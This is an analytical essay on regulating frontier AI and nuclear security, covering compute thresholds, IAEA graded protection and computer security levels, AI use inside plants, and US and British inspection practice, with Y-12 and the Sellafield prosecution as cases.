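Training methods have changed since the EU set its threshold for training compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning and used more computing time for each answer. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the computing used to pre-train GPT-4o. This is a best guess, because OpenAI has not published the figures, but it suggests that two models trained with almost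 the same amount of computing can have very different abilities.

A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. Rules typically count the computing used to train the small model and leave out most of what went into the large one. Tools for running code and searching the web also let a model do more without changing the total computing used to train it.

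In December 2026 Anthropic released figures on how its models were trained, in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Under California's definition, a model below that threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

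*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays from Anthropic that the count includes the later stages of training. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from a difference in what Anthropic and California count. A reply in the thread points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above the threshold. If they are, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53, even though some of its models would fall below the threshold.

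Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, and that the company had been recommending 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, though a lower threshold would also cover smaller competitors.

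David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had made that objection a few days earlier, warning that the lower threshold could burden smaller developers and help richer laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The article puts the threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's figures undermine that comparison, since several of its leading models used less than a tenth of 10²⁷. But the concern about cost remains, because a small company whose model crosses 10²⁵ may have far fewer lawyers and safety staff than Anthropic.

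A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because more developers can afford a training run of any given size as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models the existing thresholds will capture over time. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

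One group of analysts expects that the compute threshold will have to rise, while Anthropic wants California's to fall. Both can be right, because some ordinary models will end up above the threshold and some very capable ones are already below it. Raising it would exempt more of the capable models, and lowering it would cover more of the ordinary ones. Epoch AI thinks regular updates would be enough if developers were only getting more out of pre-training. They are probably not enough when the methods change, because nobody has a good understanding of how much each kind of computing adds to a model's abilities.

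If another single measurement replaces compute, it may also become outdated. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, together with other measurements. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Kaplan explains that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, so it cannot measure what that stage adds.

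Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, according to Radar Digital. A rule can therefore make the proxy it relies on go out of date faster, because once extra duties depend on a number, companies have a reason to make progress in ways that number doesn't count.

The natural alternative to a compute threshold is to test what a model can do, but tests have problems too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test, which is roughly how Epoch AI would use it, but it is a poor rule if models below the threshold get no further scrutiny.

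### Measures that keep their value

Some measures on a list stay useful for a long time because their value does not depend much on how capable the attacker's software is. One example is the two-person rule, under which nobody can enter certain areas or do certain jobs alone. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear reactor in Belgium, and investigators never identified the person. According to NTI, Belgium then expanded surveillance and required two or three people to be present for more kinds of work.

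Under a two-person rule, an insider with a better AI model would still have to deceive or recruit the colleague who is watching. The model might help the insider write a convincing excuse for being in the room or forge an instruction from a manager. The rule fails if the colleague is an accomplice or has stopped paying attention, but both were possible long before language models.

Isolating a control system from outside networks works in a similar way. A model cannot send commands over a connection that does not exist, however good it is at hacking. A remote attacker would have to get malicious software into the building, perhaps on a contractor's laptop or a memory stick. Better models could make that software more effective, so isolation does not stop every attack.

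The IAEA's preference for stability makes sense for measures like these. A regulator can leave a two-person rule unchanged for twenty years while changing the deadline for software repairs every few months. If it put both on the same timetable, either the repair deadline would go out of date or the regulator would have to reopen a rule that still works.

Operators can still lose a durable measure through their own decisions. NTI notes that small modular reactors, a newer type of plant that several countries want to build, may rely more on digital systems and remote operation. If staff run a reactor from another city, its controls need an outside connection, so the operator loses the protection of isolation.

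## How does a graded approach decide how much protection is enough?

A security measure can stay effective for decades and still waste money where it isn't needed. A two-person rule, for example, can double the staff for every job it covers, so someone has to decide which jobs justify it. Nuclear regulators decide by grading each target and then describing the attacker that its protection has to stop.

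### What a thief could take

For theft, the grade depends on how hard it would be to make a nuclear explosive from the material. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations divide material that has not been in a reactor into three categories.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Under 2 kg but over 500 g | 500 g or less but over 15 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | Under 5 kg but over 1 kg | 1 kg or less but over 15 g |
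| Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | None | 10 kg or more | Under 10 kg but over 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The uranium weights count only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enriching uranium means raising its share of this isotope. Fresh fuel for most power reactors belongs in the bottom row, so a plant can hold tonnes of it in Category III. By contrast, two kilograms of plutonium need the strictest protection. The IAEA asks only for prudent management of amounts too small for Category III.

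Nuclear fuel can change category through use. Ordinary power-reactor fuel typically contains about 1 per cent plutonium when it leaves the reactor, and stores of used fuel usually hold more than two kilograms of plutonium, which by weight would be Category I. The IAEA puts used fuel in Category II because its radiation makes it harder to steal, but the radiation weakens over the years, and the state may then have to reconsider the category.

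Regulators also have to decide which material to count together. Suppose two buildings inside the same fence each hold 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Each would be Category II on its own, but if a thief could take all 8 kilograms in a single attack, the IAEA puts the whole amount in Category I. The operator can avoid the higher category by showing that one attacker is unlikely to get both, for example because each building has its own protection and there are enough guards to deal with attacks on both at once, or because different groups of employees run them.

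The IAEA also offers formulas for adding up different materials. A simple way is to divide each amount by its Category I threshold and add the results. A site with 1.2 kilograms of plutonium (0.6 of the threshold) and 2.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (0.5) has a total of 1.1. Because the total is more than 1, the site would need Category I protection even though neither material reaches that category alone.

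### What a saboteur could release

These categories are of little use for judging sabotage risk. Fresh highly enriched uranium fuel is a serious theft risk, but a saboteur who blew it up would release little radiation. After use in a reactor, the same fuel is harder to steal and much more dangerous if dispersed.

Each state therefore sets two thresholds for radiological harm. The lower threshold marks "unacceptable" consequences, and a state may set it as low as a small release in one part of the site. The higher threshold marks "high" consequences, a large release that seriously affects people and the environment outside the site. Below the lower threshold, the operator only has to secure safety equipment and control access to it. Between the two, the state can grade its requirements. Above the higher threshold, the operator must identify the plant's vital areas and give them the strongest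 protection. These areas contain the equipment or material that a saboteur could use to cause a large release.

An operator can find out where a target falls by calculating the radiation dose that people at the site boundary would receive if it were sabotaged. The IAEA also gives a simpler example based on a reactor's heat output. Above 100 megawatts, sabotage could cause severe health effects off site. Between 2 and 100 megawatts, people nearby might need urgent protection, and at 2 megawatts or less only people on site would. A large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, which puts it well inside the top group. Heat output is only a rough measure of potential harm, but an inspector can check it easily, and it does not become less accurate when AI models improve.

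### Which attacker the protection has to stop

How thick a wall needs to be depends on who might try to get through it, so an operator cannot decide this from the grade alone. The state therefore writes a threat assessment, which describes the motives, intentions and abilities of possible attackers, including insiders. Intelligence services, police, customs and the military may all contribute.

For the highest grades, the state turns this assessment into a design basis threat, a description of the attackers the operator must design and evaluate its protection against. An invented example is eight people with explosives and power tools, help from one employee, and the skill to falsify a camera feed. States keep the real ones secret. The IAEA recommends a design basis threat for Category I material and for sites where sabotage could have high radiological consequences. At lower grades, a regulator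 using the prescriptive approach can choose the measures itself, based on the threat assessment.

The state must also decide how often the protection may fail. Risk combines the chance of an attack with the harm it would do, which gives a simple formula:

R = p × s × C

Here p is the chance that somebody attempts an attack, s is the chance that it succeeds, and C is the harm. Nobody can estimate p well, so planners may set it to 1, which assumes that an attack is certain. The IAEA calls the result conditional risk.

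If a successful attack would do 100 units of harm at one site and 10 at another, and the state accepts a conditional risk of 1 at each, protection must keep the attacker's chance of success to at most 1 per cent at the first site and 10 per cent at the second. The first site will therefore need more and better layers of protection. In practice, the chance of success is very hard to estimate, and the IAEA accepts rougher judgements of high and low risk instead.

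No calculation can show that a conditional risk of 1 is low enough. The IAEA leaves the state to decide what is low enough, and the state has to accept whatever risk remains. How much protection is enough is therefore partly a political choice, and the public can check little of it because the design basis threat is secret.

### When attackers improve

Suppose better AI planning triples an attacker's chance of success at both invented sites, to 3 per cent and 30 per cent. The conditional risk at each site rises to 3. The harm has not changed, so both sites keep their grades.

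The state has to correct this in its description of the threat. The IAEA suggests, for example, deciding each year whether the threat assessment needs an update. In its 2018 guide, the IAEA already tells states to consider attacks on computer systems, including attacks that falsify data. To account for AI, states could plausibly also assume that attackers of modest skill have a plan as good as a specialist's.

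How quickly such a change affects a site depends on the site's grade and the regulator's approach. An operator that works to a design basis threat has to check its protection against the new version and propose improvements. A site in Category II or III may have only a list of measures that the regulator derived from the old assessment, so its operator has nothing to recheck until the regulator rewrites the list.

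This result is awkward because the experts in the 2025 workshops thought AI might help an attacker of modest ability find weak targets, and such attackers could choose the sites that adapt most slowly. An attack there would do less harm, which is a good reason to spend less on those sites, but it doesn't justify leaving their requirements unchanged for years.

### Grading a plant's computers

A power plant has thousands of digital devices, and few operators could analyse each one separately. The IAEA's 2021 technical guide, *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities*, describes how to grade them. The method starts from functions, the jobs the plant needs done. The operator gives each function a computer security level according to the worst that could happen if an attacker compromised it. The system that performs the function gets the same level.

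The operator then groups systems into zones and puts barriers between them. All systems in a zone have the same security level, which must be strict enough for the most important function in it. A plant can have several zones at one level, for example to keep a backup system apart from the system it backs up.

The table applies the IAEA's example levels to an invented power plant.

| Function | If an attacker altered or disabled the system | Level | How the operator separates it |
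|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the reactor down to prevent an accident | Radiation could harm people off site | 1 | Equipment in a single vital area, with no outside network; data can only flow out |
| Raise and lower the reactor's power | The plant could become less safe in normal operation | 2 | Own network, with equipment in vital areas and protected cables between them |
| Show alarms and readings to staff | Power generation could suffer, but not safety | 3 | Linked networks inside the protected part of the site |
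| Run the office computers | No immediate effect, but plant performance could suffer later | 4 | No wired, wireless or portable connection to levels 1 to 3 |
| Give control-room staff email | No effect on safety or output | 5 | Separate network and a separate part of the control room |

The shutdown system gets the most thorough isolation because it can work without instructions from outside. Its readings leave through a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction. Control room staff can watch the system on a screen, but nobody can send it commands through that connection. The screen is a separate system with a different function, so it can be level 2.

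The power control system can't have the same arrangement, because staff have to send it commands. The operator instead isolates the whole path between the control room and the equipment from everything at levels 3 to 5. An attacker who took over the email computer would have no direct connection to the control system.

A plant system's computer security level can differ from its safety class. Perimeter fence alarms, for example, play no part in running the reactor and may have no safety class. But they belong at level 2 under the IAEA's example criteria, because their failure would weaken the plant's physical protection.

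Old control rooms make the scheme harder to apply. A single console may control several systems with different security levels, and the operator then has to protect all of it at the strictest level, which wastes effort on the minor functions. Splitting the functions into separate systems also adds work, because each new system needs its own connections and every connection needs a barrier. The IAEA expects operators to go through the design several times before they find a good balance.

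Even an isolated zone needs updates, and the IAEA describes how an attacker could exploit them. In one scenario, an engineer downloads a genuine software update at home on a laptop infected with malware. Company policy forbids bringing the laptop into the plant, so the engineer copies the update to a USB stick. The malware copies itself to the stick too, spreads from an engineering workstation through the plant's network and forces a shutdown. The engineer followed the rule about laptops, but nobody had considered other ways of bringing software into the plant.

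### Grading AI inside the plant

Operators also want to use AI themselves, a use that Case Lackner and Kara's project left out. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, grades such systems by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how autonomous they are. Autonomy ranges from a tool that helps a person decide to a system that acts with little or no human involvement.

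Operators may have more freedom where failure would do little harm. When failure could do serious harm, the AI's autonomy matters a great deal because it determines whether anyone can check the output in time. An AI tool that helps engineers maintain a reactor's safety system may make a dangerous mistake, but the engineers can verify its work before they act on it. If AI controls or protects the reactor directly, there may be no time to check, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it fails.

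Operators can easily grade an AI system too low if they don't follow its consequences beyond the machine it was bought for. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses data from a plant's turbines and recommends less maintenance. Turbines are not safety equipment, but with less maintenance they may stop unexpectedly more often. Each stop can shut down the reactor and put an unnecessary demand on the system that protects it.

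The three regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can understand more of the ways it might fail. They think AI would be very hard to justify where failure would have extremely serious consequences. They are less concerned about a robot that handles hazardous material inside a sealed glovebox, because the chance that it damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares workers. They state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, so this scheme has no legal force.

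The British regulator was already working on this question in February 2024, seven months before the joint paper. *Regulating AI for Nuclear Security* (Cain, 2024), a presentation from that month, divides possible uses of AI into advice, supervision and control. It also considers a system's authority, the significance of its task, the complexity of the application and whether the AI keeps learning after installation. Cain says operators should introduce AI in phases where failure could affect safety or security. The regulator had also run two trial exercises with industry and academics, one on a robotic arm in a glovebox and one on using AI to judge whether a plant's structures were still sound.

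An operator could combine this way of grading AI with the IAEA's computer security levels. An AI model on a developer's servers could not run the shutdown system, because that system is at level 1, which nothing outside may send data to. The model could receive readings through the data diode and advise the staff. The hardware would keep the AI's authority low, however capable the model became. An attacker who manipulated the model might still mislead the staff, so they would need another way to check its advice.

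### Documents that reveal more together

The IAEA's example criteria for computer security levels are based on what would happen if an attacker altered or disabled a system. Because they leave out what an attacker could learn from the system, operators have to grade information separately, including drawings stored on an office server.

In another of the IAEA's scenarios, a plant sells its old control system without wiping it, and the buyer finds project files, network diagrams and passwords. The buyer uses them to write convincing emails to staff, and combines the replies with the files to plan an attack that is partly physical and partly digital.

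States usually grade documents one by one, with labels such as secret, confidential and restricted. This works badly when each document is harmless alone but the collection is not. Nuclear material is much easier to grade because an inspector can add up the kilograms, whereas the sensitivity of a collection of documents can't be calculated by adding up its parts. For example, an attacker may learn more from a cleaning rota and a floor plan together than from a hundred rotas.

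A collection of documents can have a higher classification than any document in it, and documents that are not sensitive on their own can become sensitive because of the connections between them, according to the IAEA's draft *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025). The draft revises the IAEA's 2015 guide on information security and had reached the final stages before publication by autumn 2025. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a conference paper by StJohn-Green and a colleague, says the 2015 guide did not deal with this problem systematically. It also says the guide did not properly cover inference, in which an attacker works out a missing fact from the ones available.

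In the draft, the IAEA also suggests that organisations handle all requests for information in one office, because attackers may send requests to several departments and combine the answers. It wants organisations to reconsider classifications when threats or technology change, and AI that can combine scattered documents is a good reason to do so.

These changes are sensible, but the operator still has to find the dangerous combinations, which is the hardest part. The IAEA gives no method for doing this, and it admits that the person who classifies a document may not see how an attacker could use it. With 200 documents, there are 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, which is too many to review by hand.

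An operator could ask an AI model to look for them, as an attacker would, but this creates a new risk if the model belongs to an outside company. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn that giving commercial AI models sensitive nuclear data could help weapons spread. Running an open-weight model on an isolated computer would avoid sending the documents to anyone, but the operator would have to protect that computer as strictly as the most sensitive information the model might find.

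Reclassification also comes too late to protect much of what is already public. The IAEA accepts that a stricter label may be useless once a document has spread widely.

### Does grading become a way to relax the rules?

A regulator can use a graded approach to reduce requirements as well as add them. In 2025, the British government appointed a taskforce to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without making them less safe. Fingleton (2025), who led it, argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that Britain has become the world's most expensive country for such projects, partly because regulators often make costly decisions that are out of proportion to the risk.

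One of Fingleton's targets is the radiation dose below which British inspectors stop asking for improvements. For people outside a site in normal operation, it is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The regulator started from a risk of death of one in a million a year, which British guidance treats as broadly acceptable. It then assumed that each sievert of radiation adds 5 per cent to the risk of death, and that this holds in proportion down to the smallest dose:

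0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts

The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, fifty times the target, and the average person in Britain already receives more than a hundred times the target each year. Defenders of the target say inspectors only use it to decide when to stop asking for lower doses. Fingleton answers that operators treat it as a goal and spend money to reach it. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the danger had barely changed.

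Fingleton also describes a developer that added expensive air filters to its reactor design during the regulators' assessment. The filters reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that is right, the money would almost certainly have done more good elsewhere. However, the case studies are hard to check because the review does not reference the evidence behind them, partly so that people could speak openly.

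The review recommends that the government, rather than regulators, define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. Regulators would normally have to accept a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as low enough. The government would also change the legal test for refusing a safety measure. An operator can currently refuse one only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which in practice can mean ten times the benefit at the upper end of the risk scale. Under the new test, the cost would only have to be disproportionate.

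Guerra and Khlaaf see the pressure for such changes very differently. AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies up to about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this mismatch is pushing governments to weaken long-established radiation standards without tested replacements, and to reduce the independence of nuclear regulators. Politicians who treat AI as a race may exaggerate the benefits of new reactors when weighing them against the risks. AI companies that invest in their own nuclear suppliers also have a conflict of interest.

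Their report predates the taskforce's final report and cites only the interim findings, so it does not address Fingleton's detailed case. Much of their criticism concerns the United States. But the British review gives some support to their suspicion about motives. It lists power for AI data centres among the reasons for reform, and Fingleton told the prime minister that Britain cannot be an AI superpower without leading in advanced nuclear technology.

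The two reports also disagree about radiation at low doses. Fingleton points out that the assumption behind the 0.02 figure is very uncertain at those doses, and that the International Commission on Radiological Protection warns against using it to calculate deaths from tiny doses. This is a fair objection to a precise target, but it does not show that a higher dose is harmless, and Guerra and Khlaaf are right to ask what would replace the old method.

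Neither report is mainly about protection against attackers, and the British review excludes nuclear security altogether, so nobody can cite it as a finding that guards or computer barriers are excessive. Its proposal that the government should decide how much risk to tolerate would change little in security, where the state already does so. Applying its cost test to security would be more dangerous, because the test takes account of how likely the harm is. For a deliberate attack, that likelihood is the p in the formula, which nobody can estimate well. An official who wanted to save money could choose a low figure and justify almost any cut.

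The IAEA has a more suitable rule for reducing protection. A state may protect diluted nuclear material less strictly, because a thief would have to carry away and process much more of it, but someone must first evaluate how much difference the dilution makes and document the result. A later regulator can also use the documented reason to judge when to reverse the decision, for example if it relied on radiation to deter thieves and the radiation has since decayed.

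## Does regulating by result protect better than regulating by list?

Once a state has decided how much protection a site needs, the regulator can tell the operator either which measures to install or which result to achieve. Few studies compare the two approaches against the same threat, so most of the evidence comes from mock attacks, insurance claims and a handful of failures. That evidence is much stronger for testing, under either approach, than for choosing one approach over the other.

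### What the IAEA recommends

In its 2018 guide, the IAEA treats the prescriptive, performance-based and combined approaches as useful in different situations.

| | Prescriptive | Performance-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator has to | Install the required measures and keep them working | Design a system and show that it meets the objectives | Do one or the other, depending on the subject or the material |
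| The regulator has to | Work out which measures are enough | Set objectives and judge the operator's evidence | Do both |
| If every measure works but an attacker could still succeed | The state is mainly responsible | The operator has failed to meet the objectives | It depends on which part fell short |
| Details of the threat | Stay with the state | Go to the operator, who must protect them | Go to the operator where results are required |
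| Suits | Low threat and low consequences, or states that cannot assess the threat in detail | Material that is a higher theft risk, and protection against sabotage | States that want flexibility for some sites or subjects |

A performance-based approach allows different combinations of measures. If guards are stationed beside a vault, a door that resists cutting for three minutes may be enough. At a remote site where guards need ten minutes to arrive, a six-minute door is too weak. A rule requiring six-minute doors everywhere would waste money at the first site and leave the second exposed.

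Regulating by result requires expertise from both the operator, who has to design and test a whole security system, and the regulator, who has to recognise when the operator's case for that system is weak. The state also has to share part of its threat assessment or design basis threat (its description of the attackers) with the operator, which gives spies one more place to look for that information.

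Prescribed measures are simpler to install and inspect. The IAEA thinks they may suit Category III material, the lowest category, where the threat is fairly low. But an operator who has installed every listed measure has no duty to ask whether those measures are still enough. This is a serious weakness when attackers improve quickly, because the operator usually knows the site better than anyone in government.

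The IAEA links testing mainly to the performance-based approach, but it also recommends performance tests at every site that holds Category I or II material or where sabotage could have high radiological consequences. A regulator can therefore prescribe the measures and still test whether they would stop an attack. The guide suggests some tests every year and a force-on-force exercise, in which the site's guards defend it against a mock attack team, at least every two to three years.

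### Mock attacks on American nuclear sites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs these exercises at each nuclear power plant every three years, and at the two fuel facilities it regulates that hold Category I material. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the method and the results for 2025.

Inspectors first walk round the site, note where the defenders are and use a model of the site to play through possible attacks. They then write scenarios aimed at the site's likely weak points, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. In the exercise, the mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the used fuel. At the fuel facilities, the scenario can also be a theft. Electronic equipment simulates the gunfire, and a second guard force protects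 the real site meanwhile.

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 inspections, each with two planned exercises. Bad weather stopped two of the 36 exercises, and a lapse in government funding stopped one more. Of the 33 that went ahead, the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers reach some of the equipment, but the guards save enough to prevent the worst outcome. In an ineffective one, the guards fail to carry out the site's protective strategy as the approved plans require.

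There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two in a year. They are good evidence for testing, because the NRC had approved these sites' security plans and the guards still could not carry them out properly during the exercises.

The results are much weaker evidence of how a real attack would end. Two failures in 33 exercises is 6 per cent, but with so few exercises the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. The scenarios target weak points, which makes them harder than an average attack might be. But a site knows that an exercise is coming, because it has to provide a second guard force. The mock attackers also have only the abilities in the design basis threat, so a site can do well in an exercise even if that threat is outdated.

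All eight exercises in which the defence did not work led to "green" findings, the lowest of the NRC's four grades, which means very low security significance. That grade is surprisingly mild, but the NRC withholds the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the failures were minor or the grading was lenient.

At power plants, 26 cyber inspections led to 41 of the year's 61 findings, compared with five from the force-on-force inspections, which stage mock attacks. Almost all of the 61 were of very low significance, and the NRC expects the cyber figure to fall as operators' programmes mature. Still, a site could repel every mock attack and have weak computer security. The exercise cannot show how the guards would cope without alarms or cameras unless the scenario lets the attackers interfere with them through the network.

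Test results also go out of date. By the AI Security Institute's two estimates, AI hacking ability would grow about 23-fold or about 200-fold in the three years between exercises. The exercise's findings about fences and guards would stay useful longer than its findings about computers.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 site in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the wall of the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans and hammered on the concrete before a guard confronted them.

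The inspector general of the US Energy Department, which owns the site, investigated. Staff could have seen the intruders on camera, but the cameras they needed were out of order. Staff had also grown used to false alarms, and guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. Earlier reviews had missed the failed equipment.

A realistic test of the site as it was that night would have exposed the problem, and so would a checklist that required inspectors to confirm each camera was working. A mock attack arranged months ahead might have missed it, because managers have good reason to repair the cameras before the visitors arrive. For this reason, the IAEA recommends unannounced as well as announced inspections, including outside normal working hours.

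### Who should run the test?

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC held a force-on-force inspection at each plant only once every eight years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In April 2026 the commission voted to change the programme again. Under the staff's proposal, inspection time would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, and operators would conduct the exercises. After the 2026–2028 round, the NRC plans to watch a single exercise run by the operator.

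The vote also covered other security inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* explains that inspectors should assess a plant's overall security instead of reviewing a list of separate requirements. The NRC expects this to take about half the resources.

Looking at the whole system is a good idea, since the system can fail even when separate items pass. But that doesn't mean the work needs half the effort. If a site's guards would lose one mock attack in ten, two exercises have a 19 per cent chance of revealing at least one loss, compared with 10 per cent for one exercise.

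The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that the NRC is phasing out an independent programme that Congress ordered after the 2001 attacks. Its *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) links the decision to the Trump administration's growing interference in the NRC's work.

It is normal for operators to run tests. The IAEA expects them to do so, and expects regulators to check the methods and data. But an operator who writes the scenario can choose one that its guards will win. Y-12 is a warning, because federal officials had relied heavily on the contractor's own assurances. The NRC could keep much of the benefit of the old exercises if its inspectors still chose the scenarios, even if the operator organised everything else.

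In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed new security rules for reactors. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) describes a shift from prescriptive rules to performance-based criteria, which would give operators more flexibility and suit a wider range of reactor designs. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says the clear aim is to save reactor owners money on guards and security programmes. The group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* also points out that the NRC recently abolished the security office it had set up after the 2001 attacks.

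The group had made a similar complaint in January about the Energy Department's directives for experimental reactors. The department had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with standards that the group considers vague and hard to enforce (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026)).

Lyman has argued for strong nuclear security for years and could be expected to oppose these changes, but their timing is still worrying. A performance-based rule is only as good as the measurement of performance, and the NRC plans to loosen its lists while giving up much of its own testing.

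The NRC's recent figures show how hard it can be to judge security when inspections change. In 2025 it made 64 findings, 48 per cent fewer than in 2024, although the number of inspections fell by only 10 per cent. The NRC attributes the drop partly to fewer problems in areas such as computer security and access control, and partly to its shift towards more risk-informed inspections. Since June 2025 its inspectors have also normally checked only the minimum number of samples. Some plants may well have improved, but checking fewer samples also usually leads to fewer findings.

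### The case for a basic list

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is close to a pure checklist. Since 2014 it has certified organisations that have five kinds of basic control: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access, and protection against malware. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims.

That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because organisations choose whether to get certified. Suppose 1,000 careful firms make 10 claims a year between them, and 1,000 careless firms make 100. If all the careful firms and none of the careless ones get certified, certified firms will make 90 per cent fewer claims, even if certification has no effect.

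The controls probably prevent some attacks, since most successful attacks still rely on well-known methods. To find out how many, an evaluator could compare the same firms' claims before and after certification, or offer free certification to a randomly chosen group of firms and follow the rest as well.

A basic list may also work better against ordinary criminals than against someone who wants nuclear material. A criminal who finds one firm's systems well protected can try thousands of others. Very few sites hold plutonium, so a thief who wants some has more reason to keep looking for a way in. A list therefore makes more sense for a plant's suppliers and office computers than as the main protection for a vault.

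### New Zealand's leaking homes

Performance-based rules can fail badly when nobody can judge the result. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that specified results, such as walls that keep water out. Builders then put up many homes with new kinds of cladding over untreated timber. Water got behind the cladding and could not dry out, so the frames rotted. A 2009 estimate put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

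Peter May, an American political scientist, attributed part of the failure to weak accountability. The code let builders try new methods, but the checks on those methods were too weak, and it was often unclear who was accountable for a bad one. A simple rule requiring treated timber would have prevented much of the damage.

The comparison with security has limits, because attackers, unlike rain, look for the weakest point. Failures were also easier for building regulators to detect. Rain falls on every house in the country, so failures become visible after a few years. A nuclear site may go decades without a serious attack, so weak protection can stay hidden unless someone tests it deliberately.

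### Britain's change of approach

Britain has gone further than most countries towards performance-based nuclear security, which its officials call "goal-setting". According to Stimson Center's *INSF Country Update* (2021), which draws on interviews with officials and people in the industry, the government wanted new reactors and a lighter burden on business, and nuclear safety regulation already worked this way. The update takes its general comparison of the two approaches from May.

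The first attempt, in 2012, was a document called National Objectives, Requirements and Model Standards. Operators had little say in writing it, and its wording still sounded like orders. It also included model standards, which an operator could copy without learning to judge its own risks. Inspectors and operators were used to prescriptive rules and largely carried on as before.

In 2017 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) replaced it with the Security Assessment Principles, which set high-level objectives and contain no model standards to copy. ONR had consulted the industry for several years beforehand, and some in the industry thought those discussions were as important as the final text. Operators then needed time to build their own expertise, which is harder for small operators with few security staff.

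The COVID-19 pandemic was an early test of whether the new approach could adapt quickly. Operators worked out their own changes to security and justified them to ONR, instead of waiting for instructions. Pandemic-related absence peaked at just under 20 per cent of the nuclear workforce, apparently without major disruption. Operators told the researchers that the flexibility had helped, but they have an interest in saying so, and nobody compared their sites with sites under stricter rules. Still, a rule fixing the number of guards on each shift would probably have needed an emergency exemption.

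As of 2021 nobody had evaluated whether Britain's new approach protected sites better than the old one.

### The prosecution of Sellafield Ltd

Sellafield, in north-west England, manages more radioactive waste than any other nuclear site in the world and stores plutonium. In October 2024 a court fined the company that runs it £332,500, plus about £53,000 in costs, for computer security failures between 2019 and 2023. The company pleaded guilty to three offences, according to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024). It had failed to protect sensitive nuclear information adequately on its network, and to arrange yearly checks by an authorised tester, first on the technology that runs equipment at the site and later on its ordinary IT systems.

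NucNet reports that the court heard 75 per cent of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack. In 2023 an ONR inspector noted that normal IT operations might take up to 18 months to return after a successful ransomware attack. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

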